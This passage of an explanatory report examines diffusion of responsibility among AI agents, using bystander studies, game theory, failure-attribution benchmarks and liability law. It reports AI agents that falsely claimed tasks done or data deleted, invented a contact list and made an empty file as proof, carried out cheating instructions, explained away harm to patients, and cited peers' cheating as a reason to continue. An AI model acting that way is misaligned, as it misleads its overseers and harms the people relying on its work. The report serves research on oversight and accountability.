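| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column is a calculation, because only one real student took part at a time. It uses a formula that Darley and Latané gave in a footnote:

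$$P(\text{at least one reports}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Here, $p$ is the chance that a student who believes there are $n$ witnesses makes a report. With five witnesses, each stays silent with probability 0.69, so all five stay silent with probability $0.69^5$, or about 0.16. Each student was much less likely to help in a larger group, but the greater number of potential helpers almost exactly offset this.

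However, help would have come later with more witnesses. Darley and Latané calculated that a victim with one witness had about a 50% chance of receiving help within 45 seconds, compared with zero for a victim with five witnesses.

The formula assumes that witnesses decide independently, which is plausible for students in separate rooms. In a real crowd, people may take each other's calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, so all of them may stay silent.

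The students who made no report were concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still undecided about what to do. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of others had not affected their behaviour, although the comparison between groups shows that it had. Asking purchasing managers whether they are leaving a problem to other firms might therefore reveal little.

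### What bystanders do in street conflicts

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied real crowds using surveillance footage of 219 conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. They counted bystanders as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict or help a victim, for example by holding back an aggressor.

At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of the conflicts. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four of them intervened. Victims therefore usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds of an intervention by 1.1, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6.

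These results are compatible with the bystander effect. Philpot and colleagues describe the effect on individuals as well replicated, and they cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues that found it to be small to medium. But the experiments usually involved only a few bystanders, often actors told not to help, so they could not show how often someone helps a victim on a busy street. The surveillance study did not compare each person's willingness to help in a crowd with their willingness when alone. Larger crowds may also have gathered around conflicts that were easier to stop.

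Someone who sees a fight can recognise the problem and may be able to end it, but a purchasing manager sees only one firm's spending limit and can withdraw only one firm's agent. If each of the 500 managers independently has a 1% chance of warning a regulator, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or 99.3%. Now suppose a warning is not enough, and the market's dependence on agents will fall only if at least 50 firms withdraw theirs. If each firm independently has a 1% chance of withdrawing, the expected number of withdrawals is five, and the chance of reaching 50 is practically zero.

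Shared responsibility hinders solving a problem more than it hinders raising the alarm. Reid and colleagues point out that some failures arise between different organisations' agents, where no single organisation can control them, and that no existing actor is responsible for some risks. In such cases, even a manager who feels fully responsible may have no effective option except to tell others.

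### The volunteer's dilemma

People may also leave a task to others out of self-interest, without feeling any less responsible. Diekmann analysed this situation in 1985 as the *volunteer's dilemma*. Each of $n$ people can act at a personal loss of $c$. If at least one person acts, everyone receives a benefit of $b$, which is larger than $c$; otherwise, nobody receives anything.

Let $q$ be the probability that each person waits. In equilibrium, when nobody can do better by changing strategy alone, a person who sometimes acts and sometimes waits must expect to do equally well either way:

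$$b - c = b\left(1 - q^{\,n-1}\right)$$

The left side is the payoff from acting. The right side is the payoff from waiting, which is the benefit multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other $n-1$ people acts. This simplifies to $q^{\,n-1} = c/b$, so $q = (c/b)^{1/(n-1)}$. The probability that all $n$ people wait is then

$$q^n = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

For example, if sending a warning costs a manager \$1,000 and saves each firm \$10,000 (invented figures), then $c/b$ is 0.1.

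| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 10.0% |

Someone alone would always act, because the benefit exceeds the cost. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards $c/b$ and levels off, so it is only slightly higher with 500 managers than with 100. Lowering the cost of acting would help far more than reducing the number of firms. If a simple reporting form cut the cost to \$100, the chance that none of the 500 managers sent a warning would fall to about 1%.

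The model assumes that everyone has the same payoffs, knows them, and cares only about their own. They decide once, at the same time, without talking to each other, and one volunteer is enough. The model also assumes that they all act with the same probability. Without that assumption, there are other equilibria in which one particular person acts and the rest wait, so the problem disappears if everyone knows whose job it is. That person has no reason to stop, because nobody else will step in, and the others have no reason to start, because one volunteer is enough.

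*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to voters who share information, and describes both effects of a larger group as fairly robust to changes in the game. But if the chance of success rises smoothly with effort, instead of jumping once somebody puts in a fixed amount of effort, adding people can make success more or less likely. The smooth version may fit the purchasing market better, because a manager who investigates for an hour may learn something useful without settling the matter.

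The evidence from emergencies supports only part of the model. In the seizure experiment, individuals became less likely to act as groups grew, as the model predicts. But the calculated chance that nobody acted stayed at about 15%, and on the street it fell as crowds grew. Bystanders on the street can see whether anyone else has stepped in, and many of them presumably care about the victim. A manager who doesn't know whether another firm has already written to a regulator is more like the isolated students in the seizure experiment and the players in the model.

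### What people ask machines to do

Responsibility can also weaken between a manager and the agent working for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine acts for them. Participants saw ten die rolls and, for each roll, earned the reported number in cents. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others gave instructions to a simple program.

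| How participants reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The rates were very similar in two studies, one of 597 people who had no choice of method and one of 801 people, about half of whom chose to delegate when they had the option. Köbis and colleagues argue that people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague instruction lets them profit from a lie without explicitly asking for it. The dial probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

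A purchasing manager who tells an agent to maximise savings does something similar to turning the dial. If the agent then misleads a supplier, the manager can sincerely say that nobody told it to.

In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. When the instructions called for full cheating, people carried out only about 25–40% of them, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in a game about paying tax and about 95% in the die-roll task. Replacing an employee with an agent may therefore remove someone who would have refused. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and an explicit prohibition at the end of the instructions made most of them much more honest.

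These experiments provide less evidence about groups, because each participant instructed one agent at a time and could not leave the decision to another participant. In the die-roll task, participants did not ask machines for noticeably more cheating than they asked of people, and the difference in the tax game was small. This suggests that the vagueness of an instruction matters more than whether a machine or a person receives it.

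*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation can also make people more cooperative. In a collective-risk dilemma, members of a group must give up some of their own money to avoid a likely loss for everyone. One possible reason is that people who instruct an agent in advance have to decide on a whole plan and can't lower their contributions when they become impatient with others. Whether delegation weakens responsibility probably depends on what people have to specify and when.

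### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents leave problems to each other in a similar way. They reused Shen and colleagues' sepsis and news tasks with five of Anthropic's Claude models. The ordinary team had a project manager and eight coding agents.

On the sepsis task, the gap between one agent and a team was largest for Mythos Preview, the most capable model. The share of sepsis cases its program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but at most about 5 for the two less capable models. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Shen and colleagues had found almost no sepsis gap with Opus 4.5, so a small gap with one model may not carry over to the next.

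Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts to find out why teams did worse. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that the program harmed patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did each of these less often than a single agent. Some agents saw the harm and explained it away, or said that another agent should deal with it.

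The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explained. Across all five models, single agents scored 0.241 higher than ordinary teams on a safety scale from 0 to 1. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference fell to 0.039. The share explained is

$$\frac{0.241 - 0.039}{0.241} \approx 84\%$$

On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that estimate was not statistically significant. The 84% may also overstate or understate the behaviours' causal effect, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of team but could not assign whether its agents tested the program. Teams that tested more may have differed in other ways too.

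Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole program's safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review each other's code. Naming one agent as safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the average sepsis score by 0.264 over the ordinary team. Combining the lead with a written safety document from the project manager raised it by 0.318. On the news task, the lead alone made almost no difference, but the combination closed about two-thirds of the gap.

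Responsibility worked better when one agent had it than when all eight did. We would expect this from the volunteer's dilemma, because every agent knows who is supposed to act when one agent is responsible. A firm could apply the same idea by naming one person or agent to track the total authority of all its agents. But no one can appoint a safety lead for 500 separate firms unless a regulator or trade body takes on the role.

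Part of the result has a simpler explanation. A coding agent that receives one module may ignore the rest because it is following instructions, which Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge can be sensible. Diffusion of responsibility would mean that an agent with the same instructions does less when other agents could act. Darley and Latané showed that larger groups of witnesses do worse, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not vary team size alone, so they could not show whether the same is true of larger teams of agents.

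### Agreeing with a wrong answer

Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, varied the number of other agents. They asked three models to find an identification number by connecting three facts hidden in a long computer log. The prompt always included a wrong number as a preliminary guess. It also named between zero and five fictitious AI auditors and said they would check the answer and correct any errors. When there were two or more auditors, the prompt added that they had all agreed on the wrong number.

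Three models each did the task with three kinds of background text, giving nine combinations. In eight of them, mentioning a single auditor with no stated opinion changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The large drops came when two auditors agreed on the wrong answer. GPT-5.4's accuracy then fell from 100% to 23% on software text and to 43% on general research questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 59% in its worst case, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not adopt the wrong answer in any condition with auditors.

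Despite the paper's title, these results look more like conformity than a bystander effect. If responsibility were diffusing, the model should have become less careful just because an auditor was there to correct mistakes. That may have happened in the ninth combination, where one silent auditor cut GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. But in the other combinations, the models changed their answers only after they were told what the other agents thought. Accuracy was also usually lowest with two auditors and recovered somewhat with more, although the mix of auditors changed along with their number.

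GPT-5.4 often seemed to have found the evidence for the right answer before giving the wrong one. With two auditors and software text, its written reasoning scored 0.68 out of 1 for citing the relevant facts, but its accuracy was 23%. Groups of auditors from the model's own family lowered accuracy more than mixed groups did. Purchasing agents that share a model might therefore trust each other's judgement more than they should.

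Simpler games could show whether AI agents leave costly tasks to each other when nobody has expressed an opinion. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of tests of AI agents' social behaviour, includes a volunteer's dilemma with five players, a benefit of 8 and a cost of 3. In a single round, the equilibrium above implies that each player volunteers with a probability of 22%, which leaves a 29% chance that nobody does. If nobody volunteered much more often than that, ordinary self-interest would not explain it. The test runs for ten rounds, though, so players could learn to take turns.

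*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) used a volunteer's dilemma to test whether nine models kept their public promises. The average rate of lying stayed between 35% and 41% in groups of three to ten, with no trend as groups grew. This is weak evidence against the idea that agents behave worse in larger groups, but the lying rate doesn't show how often they volunteered.

*Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) re-ran the seizure scenario with AI agents, but its results are weaker evidence about how ordinary agents behave. Its agents were designed to imitate people, and the original experiment is so well known that a language model may simply reproduce its result.

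### Deferring to other agents and making the same mistake

Agents may also fail to act because their developers trained them to follow other agents. In the Hugging Face attack, some of OpenAI's agents cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. Anderson reports that OpenAI considers its training an important cause of this deference. OpenAI had trained models to work as *subagents*, which carry out tasks assigned by a coordinating agent. A subagent may carry out a harmful task even if it would have acted differently without a coordinator. Anderson adds that agents probably found the shared message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' actions may have served more as an excuse than a motive.

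Copies of the same model may all fail to send a warning even if they don't influence each other. The earlier figure of 99.3% applies only if the 500 managers decide independently whether to send one. If 500 copies of one model each had a 1% chance of sending a warning, but always made the same choice, the chance of any warning would be only 1%. In practice, copies don't always agree, because they see different information and their outputs vary randomly. But if there is a 20% chance that no copy would recognise a particular danger, adding more copies can't raise the chance of a warning above 80%.

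These explanations call for different remedies, and experiments could tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Why an agent might not act | Change that should make it more likely to act |
|---|---|
| It leaves the problem to others (diffusion of responsibility) | Tell it that no other agent can deal with the problem |
| It copies what others say or do (imitation) | Keep the other agents but hide their opinions and actions |
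| It learned in training to follow other agents (deference) | Use a version of the model without that training |
| All copies misjudge the situation in the same way (identical models) | Add an agent that runs on a different model |

Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead is the closest to a remedy for diffusion of responsibility, but it might not help with a shared blind spot if it runs on the same model as the other agents. Anderson recommends running monitors on different models from the agents they watch, ideally models from another developer.

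Competition between operators could also favour agents that leave costly work to others, even if no developer intended this. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied a collective-risk dilemma in which the agents that earned more were copied. When the whole population was a single group, copying favoured the agent that contributed least, and the group avoided the collective loss less often. In a larger population whose members mixed at random, copying favoured agents that contributed exactly their fair share, provided the risk of a loss was moderate or high. If purchasing firms copied whichever agent saved the most money, the result might therefore depend on both how the firms were grouped and how the agents initially behaved.

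## Can a collective harm be traced to particular agents afterwards?

Even if nobody notices an accumulation while it happens, an investigator might work out afterwards which agents caused the harm. Reid and colleagues describe three ways this can fail. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but too complicated for anyone to find the decisive step. There may also be no decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions produced the harm together. Reid and colleagues call this *diffuse causation*.

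Better logging can make a decisive step easier to find, but only if there was one. In the purchasing example, perfect records would show 10,000 increases in spending limits over five years, none of which alone made the market dependent on agents. Reid and colleagues conclude that when causation is diffuse, an investigator can attribute the outcome only to all the participating agents together.

### Gaps in the records

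Each agent's log usually covers only its own part of the work. An investigator can combine the logs within one company, but combining them across companies works only if the companies have agreed on how to identify agents and share logs. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company should cryptographically sign its records, so that it can't change them later without detection. A signature shows that the company stands behind a record, but the record could still be false.

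On the open internet, nobody has the authority to give every agent an identity, so an agent that causes trouble can return under another name. Even an investigator who finds the right agent may not find the person behind it, for example if several employees share the account it uses. This makes it harder to hold anyone legally liable.

Agents' own reports are a poor substitute for logs. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts, file storage and a shared chat server. In several cases, agents reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Some claimed to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible.

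Agents that summarise their past work can also lose track of where a belief came from. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent can often check a doubtful claim against its action log within a session, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it as given. An investigator therefore needs logs from the software that carries out the agents' actions, as well as the agents' notes.

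### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village agents' search for an invented contact list shows what tracing a cause involves when good records exist. The agents were organising an event in San Francisco to celebrate a story they had written. According to AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event*, OpenAI's o3 invented the list and Claude Sonnet 3.7 created an empty file for it.

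Each of the four agents spent more than eight hours on the four-day search. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and got the addresses of the other agents and the help desk.

Lawyers and philosophers often use the "but for" test to identify a cause. An action passes the test if the outcome would not have happened without it. The table shows whether each step passes.

| Step | Would the four-day search have happened without it? |
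|---|---|
| o3 invents the list | No, there would have been nothing to look for |
| o3 tells Sonnet to look it up | Perhaps, because o3 could have asked another agent |
| Sonnet creates an empty file instead of reporting that it found no list | Probably not for so long, because the agents took the file as proof |
| One more agent joins the search | Yes, the others would have carried on |
| Opus tries to rebuild the list | Yes, the search was already under way |

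These answers are judgements, since nobody reran the experiment with one step changed. But o3's invention clearly passes the test, and Sonnet's file probably does too. The test can therefore identify several causes of one outcome, so an investigator who wants a single culprit needs another rule, such as choosing the earliest error.

The operators' choices may also have affected the outcome. AI Village considers o3 much more prone to inventing facts than the other agents, which tended to accept its claims and save them to memory. It suspects that the search for a venue, which o3 led, would have gone better with a Claude model in charge. Someone trying to prevent a repeat might therefore change the agents' roles.

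This case differs from diffuse causation because it began with an error. o3's claim that a list existed was false regardless of what the other agents did next. Reid and colleagues use the case to illustrate a gradual drift in shared understanding, which they define as having no initial error. But they also say that o3's invention started the drift, so the case is a better example of an error that spreads. In the purchasing example, by contrast, cancelling any one of the 10,000 increases would leave the market almost unchanged.

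The two accounts also differ on how the search ended. Reid and colleagues write that a human stepped in to stop it, whereas AI Village writes that the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed. Both could be partly right, since people had been telling the agents this for days. Even in a small public experiment, it can be hard to establish which action caused an outcome.

### When no single contribution is decisive

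The "but for" test fails when there are more contributions than the outcome needs. If all 11 members of a committee vote for a proposal, it would still pass if any one member had not voted for it, so the test implies that no member's vote caused it to pass.

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way around this. They ask how many other contributions would have to change before a particular one became decisive. If the smallest such number is $k$, the *degree of responsibility* of that contribution is

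$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

In the 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch sides to make it 6–5, and each remaining vote in favour would then be decisive. So $k$ is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote had been 6–5, each member of the majority would have had a degree of responsibility of 1. It is 0 for someone whose vote could not have mattered, whatever the others did.

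Now suppose that 1,000 agents each contribute one unit to a harm that needs 600 units. An agent becomes decisive only if exactly 600 contribute, so 400 of the others must drop out, and each agent scores 1/401. More generally, if $n$ agents contribute and the harm needs $t$ of them, each scores $1/(n-t+1)$.

| Agents that contribute | Others that must drop out | Each agent's score | Sum of all scores |
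|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 1 | 600 |
| 601 | 1 | 1/2 | 300.5 |
| 700 | 100 | 1/101 | 6.9 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 1/401 | 2.5 |

The score distinguishes agents that contributed from agents that had no influence, and it shows how far each was from being decisive. The scores don't add up to 1, so they can't be used directly as each agent's share of the harm. They also fall steeply as more agents join in, even though each agent does the same thing whether it is one of 600 or one of 1,000.

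The score also does not necessarily reflect the size of a contribution. Suppose the harm requires 600 units, 700 agents contribute one unit each, and another agent contributes 300. The large contributor becomes decisive once 101 small ones drop out, because the others then supply only 599 units. A small contributor becomes decisive once the large one and 100 other small ones drop out, which leaves exactly 600. Both score 1/102, even though one contributed 300 times as much as the other.

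To calculate a score, an investigator must also know the threshold at which the harm occurs. After five years, each purchasing agent in the example can commit \$134,550 a month. If the market becomes dangerously dependent when the monthly total reaches \$50 million, 372 firms are enough to cause the harm. 128 others would have to withdraw before any one firm became decisive, so each firm scores 1/129. If the threshold is \$60 million, each firm scores 1/55. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, or whether there is one. If the harm instead grows smoothly with the total, each firm makes a small difference, and the ordinary "but for" test works for that part of the harm.

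An agent can have a high degree of responsibility without having done anything wrong. Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that people should have expected given what they knew before they acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and none of them knows which one has the only live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A purchasing manager's degree of blame would similarly depend on what the manager could have known about the other 499 firms.

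The score also assumes that one cause can contribute more than another. Some philosophers accept this, and Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) discuss the idea in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute to Its Writing?*

### Finding the decisive step automatically

When a decisive step does exist, software may be able to find it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed automating this search as a new area of research and created Who&When, a collection of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. The best of the three methods they tested identified the right agent 53.5% of the time. Finding the exact step was much harder, and in September 2025 *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* put the best accuracy at 17.1%.

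Who&When defines a step as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, which is a version of the "but for" test. However, *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out that the annotators judged this by reading the logs. Some labels may therefore be wrong, and a method could then lose points for a correct answer.

Running the agents again with the step corrected would be a better test, but agents don't behave identically every time. If a team fails in nine of ten runs, and correcting one step reduces this to four, the step made failure more likely but did not fully determine it.

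The highest accuracy reported in 2026 is on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified the exact step responsible in 90.86% of 6,257 such failures. Its program learns from labelled failures which words and parts of words, such as tool names and pieces of error messages, distinguish the decisive step from the others in the same run, and doesn't use a language model to judge the steps.

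Duan and colleagues also trained and tested the program on 218 failures from TraceElephant, the benchmark that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced. Agents had produced these failures without anyone inserting an error. The program found the exact step in only 27.06% of cases, compared with 18.81% and 11.01% for the two main competing methods.

The gap has several possible causes. Runs in TraceElephant average about 27 steps, compared with about six in Who&When Pro, so there are more ways to be wrong. The program also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that can help a program predict the labels. On AFTraj, a benchmark that mixes both kinds of failure, a classifier that read one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because its better results on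 inserted errors offset its worse results on natural ones. The 27% is therefore probably a better guide to real incidents than the 91%.

Results on other tests are also well short of 91%. In a simple method from *DeFA* (2026), a language model reads the Who&When logs step by step. It found the exact step in 22–27% of runs, depending on the model, and came within three steps in about 60%, which could still save an investigator a lot of reading. *AgentSoV* (2026) reports 39.3% on Magentic-One, a system of several cooperating agents. By contrast, *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent runs out of its tests because software already identifies their errors almost perfectly.

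Finding several faults that interact is harder still. On the AEGIS benchmark, AgentSoV identified exactly the right set of faults in 46.8% of cases. GPT-5.5, going step by step, did so in 8.3%, slightly worse than the 9.0% for random guesses. GPT-5.5's top suggestion was correct 67.9% of the time, compared with 44.9% for random guesses, so it often found part of the problem.

Researchers don't always mean the same thing by a decisive step. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats it as the error whose correction would have prevented the run from failing, while CoEvo-RSI treats it as the step at which failure becomes unrecoverable. In the AI Village case, correcting o3's invention would have prevented the search, but the mistake was still recoverable at that point because Sonnet could have reported that it had found no list.

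These benchmarks start from a task that clearly failed, and they assume that at least one step was faulty. Neither is true of the purchasing agents, which did what their firms asked. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have more than one plausible explanation, but still looks for the steps that led to the failure. *DCFA* (2026) considers failures in which several errors act jointly and no single correction would fully fix the result, and labels the error whose correction would help most. If 1,000 agents contribute equally to a harm that needs only 600 of them, correcting any one agent changes nothing, so this rule can't distinguish between them.

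### Who caused the Flash Crash?

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, even though investigators had unusually good records. The crash took minutes, but two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took nearly five months to publish their main report, on September 30.

The report traced the crash to one large seller in an already nervous market. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about \$4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within moments, bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. The report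 didn't name the company, but journalists identified it as Waddell & Reed.

CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, soon disputed the emphasis on this seller. It pointed out that the seller's orders made up less than 9% of the volume while they were being executed, and that the seller sold more than half of its contracts as prices were rising again.

In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel, known as spoofing. They said his orders had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. But in *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (2017), Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin judged it highly unlikely that his orders had caused the crash, and found the regulators' original explanation consistent with the data.

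Other researchers studied the traders around the seller. *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) emphasised a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets in line.

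Incomplete records explain only part of this disagreement. The SEC had no single record of orders across all US stock markets, and in 2012 it required the exchanges to create one. But Kirilenko and colleagues had detailed records of who bought and sold the futures, and even those can't show what would have happened if the mutual fund company had sold more slowly, Sarao had not traded, or the high-frequency traders had held on to their contracts.

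The crash may have needed several of these conditions at once. If so, each would pass the "but for" test, and people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about which to call the cause. Critch and Russell's view that nobody was primarily responsible is therefore plausible, but the official report gave one seller a much larger role than their account does.

The exchange stopped the fall in futures prices without having to determine which agents had caused it. At 2:45:28 p.m., its software automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed.

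## Whom do liability law and incident reporting hold answerable?

The futures exchange could stop the Flash Crash without knowing who had caused it, but a court can't award damages without a defendant. Courts can presume fault, divide a loss or make one party pay all of it, so they don't always need a complete account of the causes. Whether such rules would work for groups of AI agents depends partly on why nobody seems answerable.

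### Too many contributors or too little control

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in 1980. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson argued for judging each official by what that person caused and chose, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

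The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* in 2004 for a different problem, which Krook (2026) summarises in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. We usually hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products, but it is hard to blame them when a machine that learns acts in ways they could neither foresee nor control. Society must then either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Krook adds that the users of AI agents can't fully predict them either, and that an agent can't be responsible itself because it is not a legal person.

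Either problem can occur without the other. The 500 purchasing managers were many hands, but each controlled the spending limit of one agent. A single agent with one developer and one user might do something that neither could have foreseen. Making the developer pay regardless of fault, a rule known as *strict liability*, would settle who pays in the single-agent case but not how a court should divide a loss among 500 firms.

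Krook's main concern is a crime that combines both problems, in which AI agents hire people online to carry out small parts of a plan. A website called RentAHuman already lets agents advertise small jobs, and one advertisement asked someone to bring a man in Barcelona a cold Pepsi. A person who unknowingly delivers something for a criminal may be innocent, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. Civil liability usually requires less, since people can owe damages for carelessness and sometimes without any fault.

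### One injury and three companies

In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, the law student Anita Srinivasan asks what happens when an agent from company X delegates to an agent from company Y, which calls an agent from company Z, and their interaction causes harm.

Suppose a private ambulance company uses X's agent to rank emergency calls. A caller speaks Portuguese, so X's agent finds a translation agent from Y. The translation is accurate but long, and Y's agent has Z's agent shorten it. Z built its agent to keep the main complaint, so the summary mentions a sore jaw but leaves out that the patient is sweating and short of breath. X's agent gives the call a low priority. The patient is having a heart attack, and the delay causes lasting damage.

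The patient could first sue the ambulance company for carelessness. If the claim succeeded, the patient might never need to know which agent went wrong. But if the ambulance company had tested X's agent thoroughly, it might fail, and the patient would have to pursue X, Y or Z.

Product liability requires a defective product that caused the injury. US courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, although the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive defines it as one. Under the American *component parts doctrine*, a company that makes a sound component is generally not liable for a defect in the finished product unless it took a substantial part in the design. Y and Z could therefore argue that their agents worked as advertised.

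That leaves X as the assembler. Anita Srinivasan objects that the doctrine assumes someone chose the components beforehand, whereas X's agent picked Y and Z itself during the call. A court might reply that X chose to sell an agent that picks its own partners, and that letting it do so unchecked is a design defect. But this would extend the doctrine to a new kind of case.

Two components can also each pass their own tests but fail when combined. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an experiment in which two models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when they worked together and under 3% when they worked separately. However, the experiment was about people misusing combinations of safe models, so a similar real-life case would have an obvious culprit.

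Agency law offers another route. Under *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and can be liable even for acts it had forbidden. The doctrine is therefore less strict than Anita Srinivasan suggests in arguing that it requires a principal who authorised the specific actions, and that the chain of authority breaks when agents delegate across companies. The more serious difficulty is that the employer is liable under this doctrine only if somebody else has committed a wrong. An AI agent can't legally commit one, and a human assistant who had followed Z's instructions might not have committed one either.

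Finally, the patient could argue that all three companies contributed to a single injury. Under *joint and several liability*, each would owe the full amount, and they could divide it among themselves. The patient would still have to show that each company was legally at fault or had supplied a defective product, and that the fault or defect contributed to the injury. Anita Srinivasan considers this nearly impossible without a record of what passed between the agents. She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who developed it, what instructions it received and what it produced.

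In this case, a log would show exactly where the symptoms were left out, but not that Z was wrong to omit them from a short summary. Logs help a court when the cause is unclear, but they can't establish fault where no one was at fault, and they don't help with diffuse causation.

### An excuse that California has banned

California's AB 316, in effect since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*).

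The law denies this defence to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI in question, so the ambulance company and the three developers would probably all lose it. Anita Srinivasan complains that the law doesn't specify which of several companies loses the defence, but the missing rule is about which of them pays.

The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow. A September amendment clarified that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault (California Legislature, 2025). X could no longer argue that its agent acted by itself, but it could argue that nobody would have foreseen Z's summary. Matthias's responsibility gap arises largely from this lack of foresight, so AB 316 closes only part of the gap, at least where liability depends on what the defendant could have foreseen.

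### Dividing the loss

Anita Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose a rule for such cases in advance, such as proportional fault, joint and several liability, or a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible. The rules differ most when one company can't pay. Suppose the patient's loss is \$900,000, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to X, 30% to Y and 20% to Z, but Y is bankrupt.

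| Rule | X pays | Z pays | Patient receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company pays only its own share | \$450,000 | \$180,000 | \$630,000 |
| Joint and several liability, with Y's share split in proportion to fault | \$642,857 | \$257,143 | \$900,000 |
| X is presumed responsible and can't show otherwise | \$900,000 | \$0 | \$900,000 |

Under joint and several liability, if one liable company goes bankrupt, the other liable companies must cover its share of the patient's damages. California generally applies this rule only to economic losses, such as medical bills, and not to pain and suffering. The rule does not help a patient who can't prove that anyone was liable.

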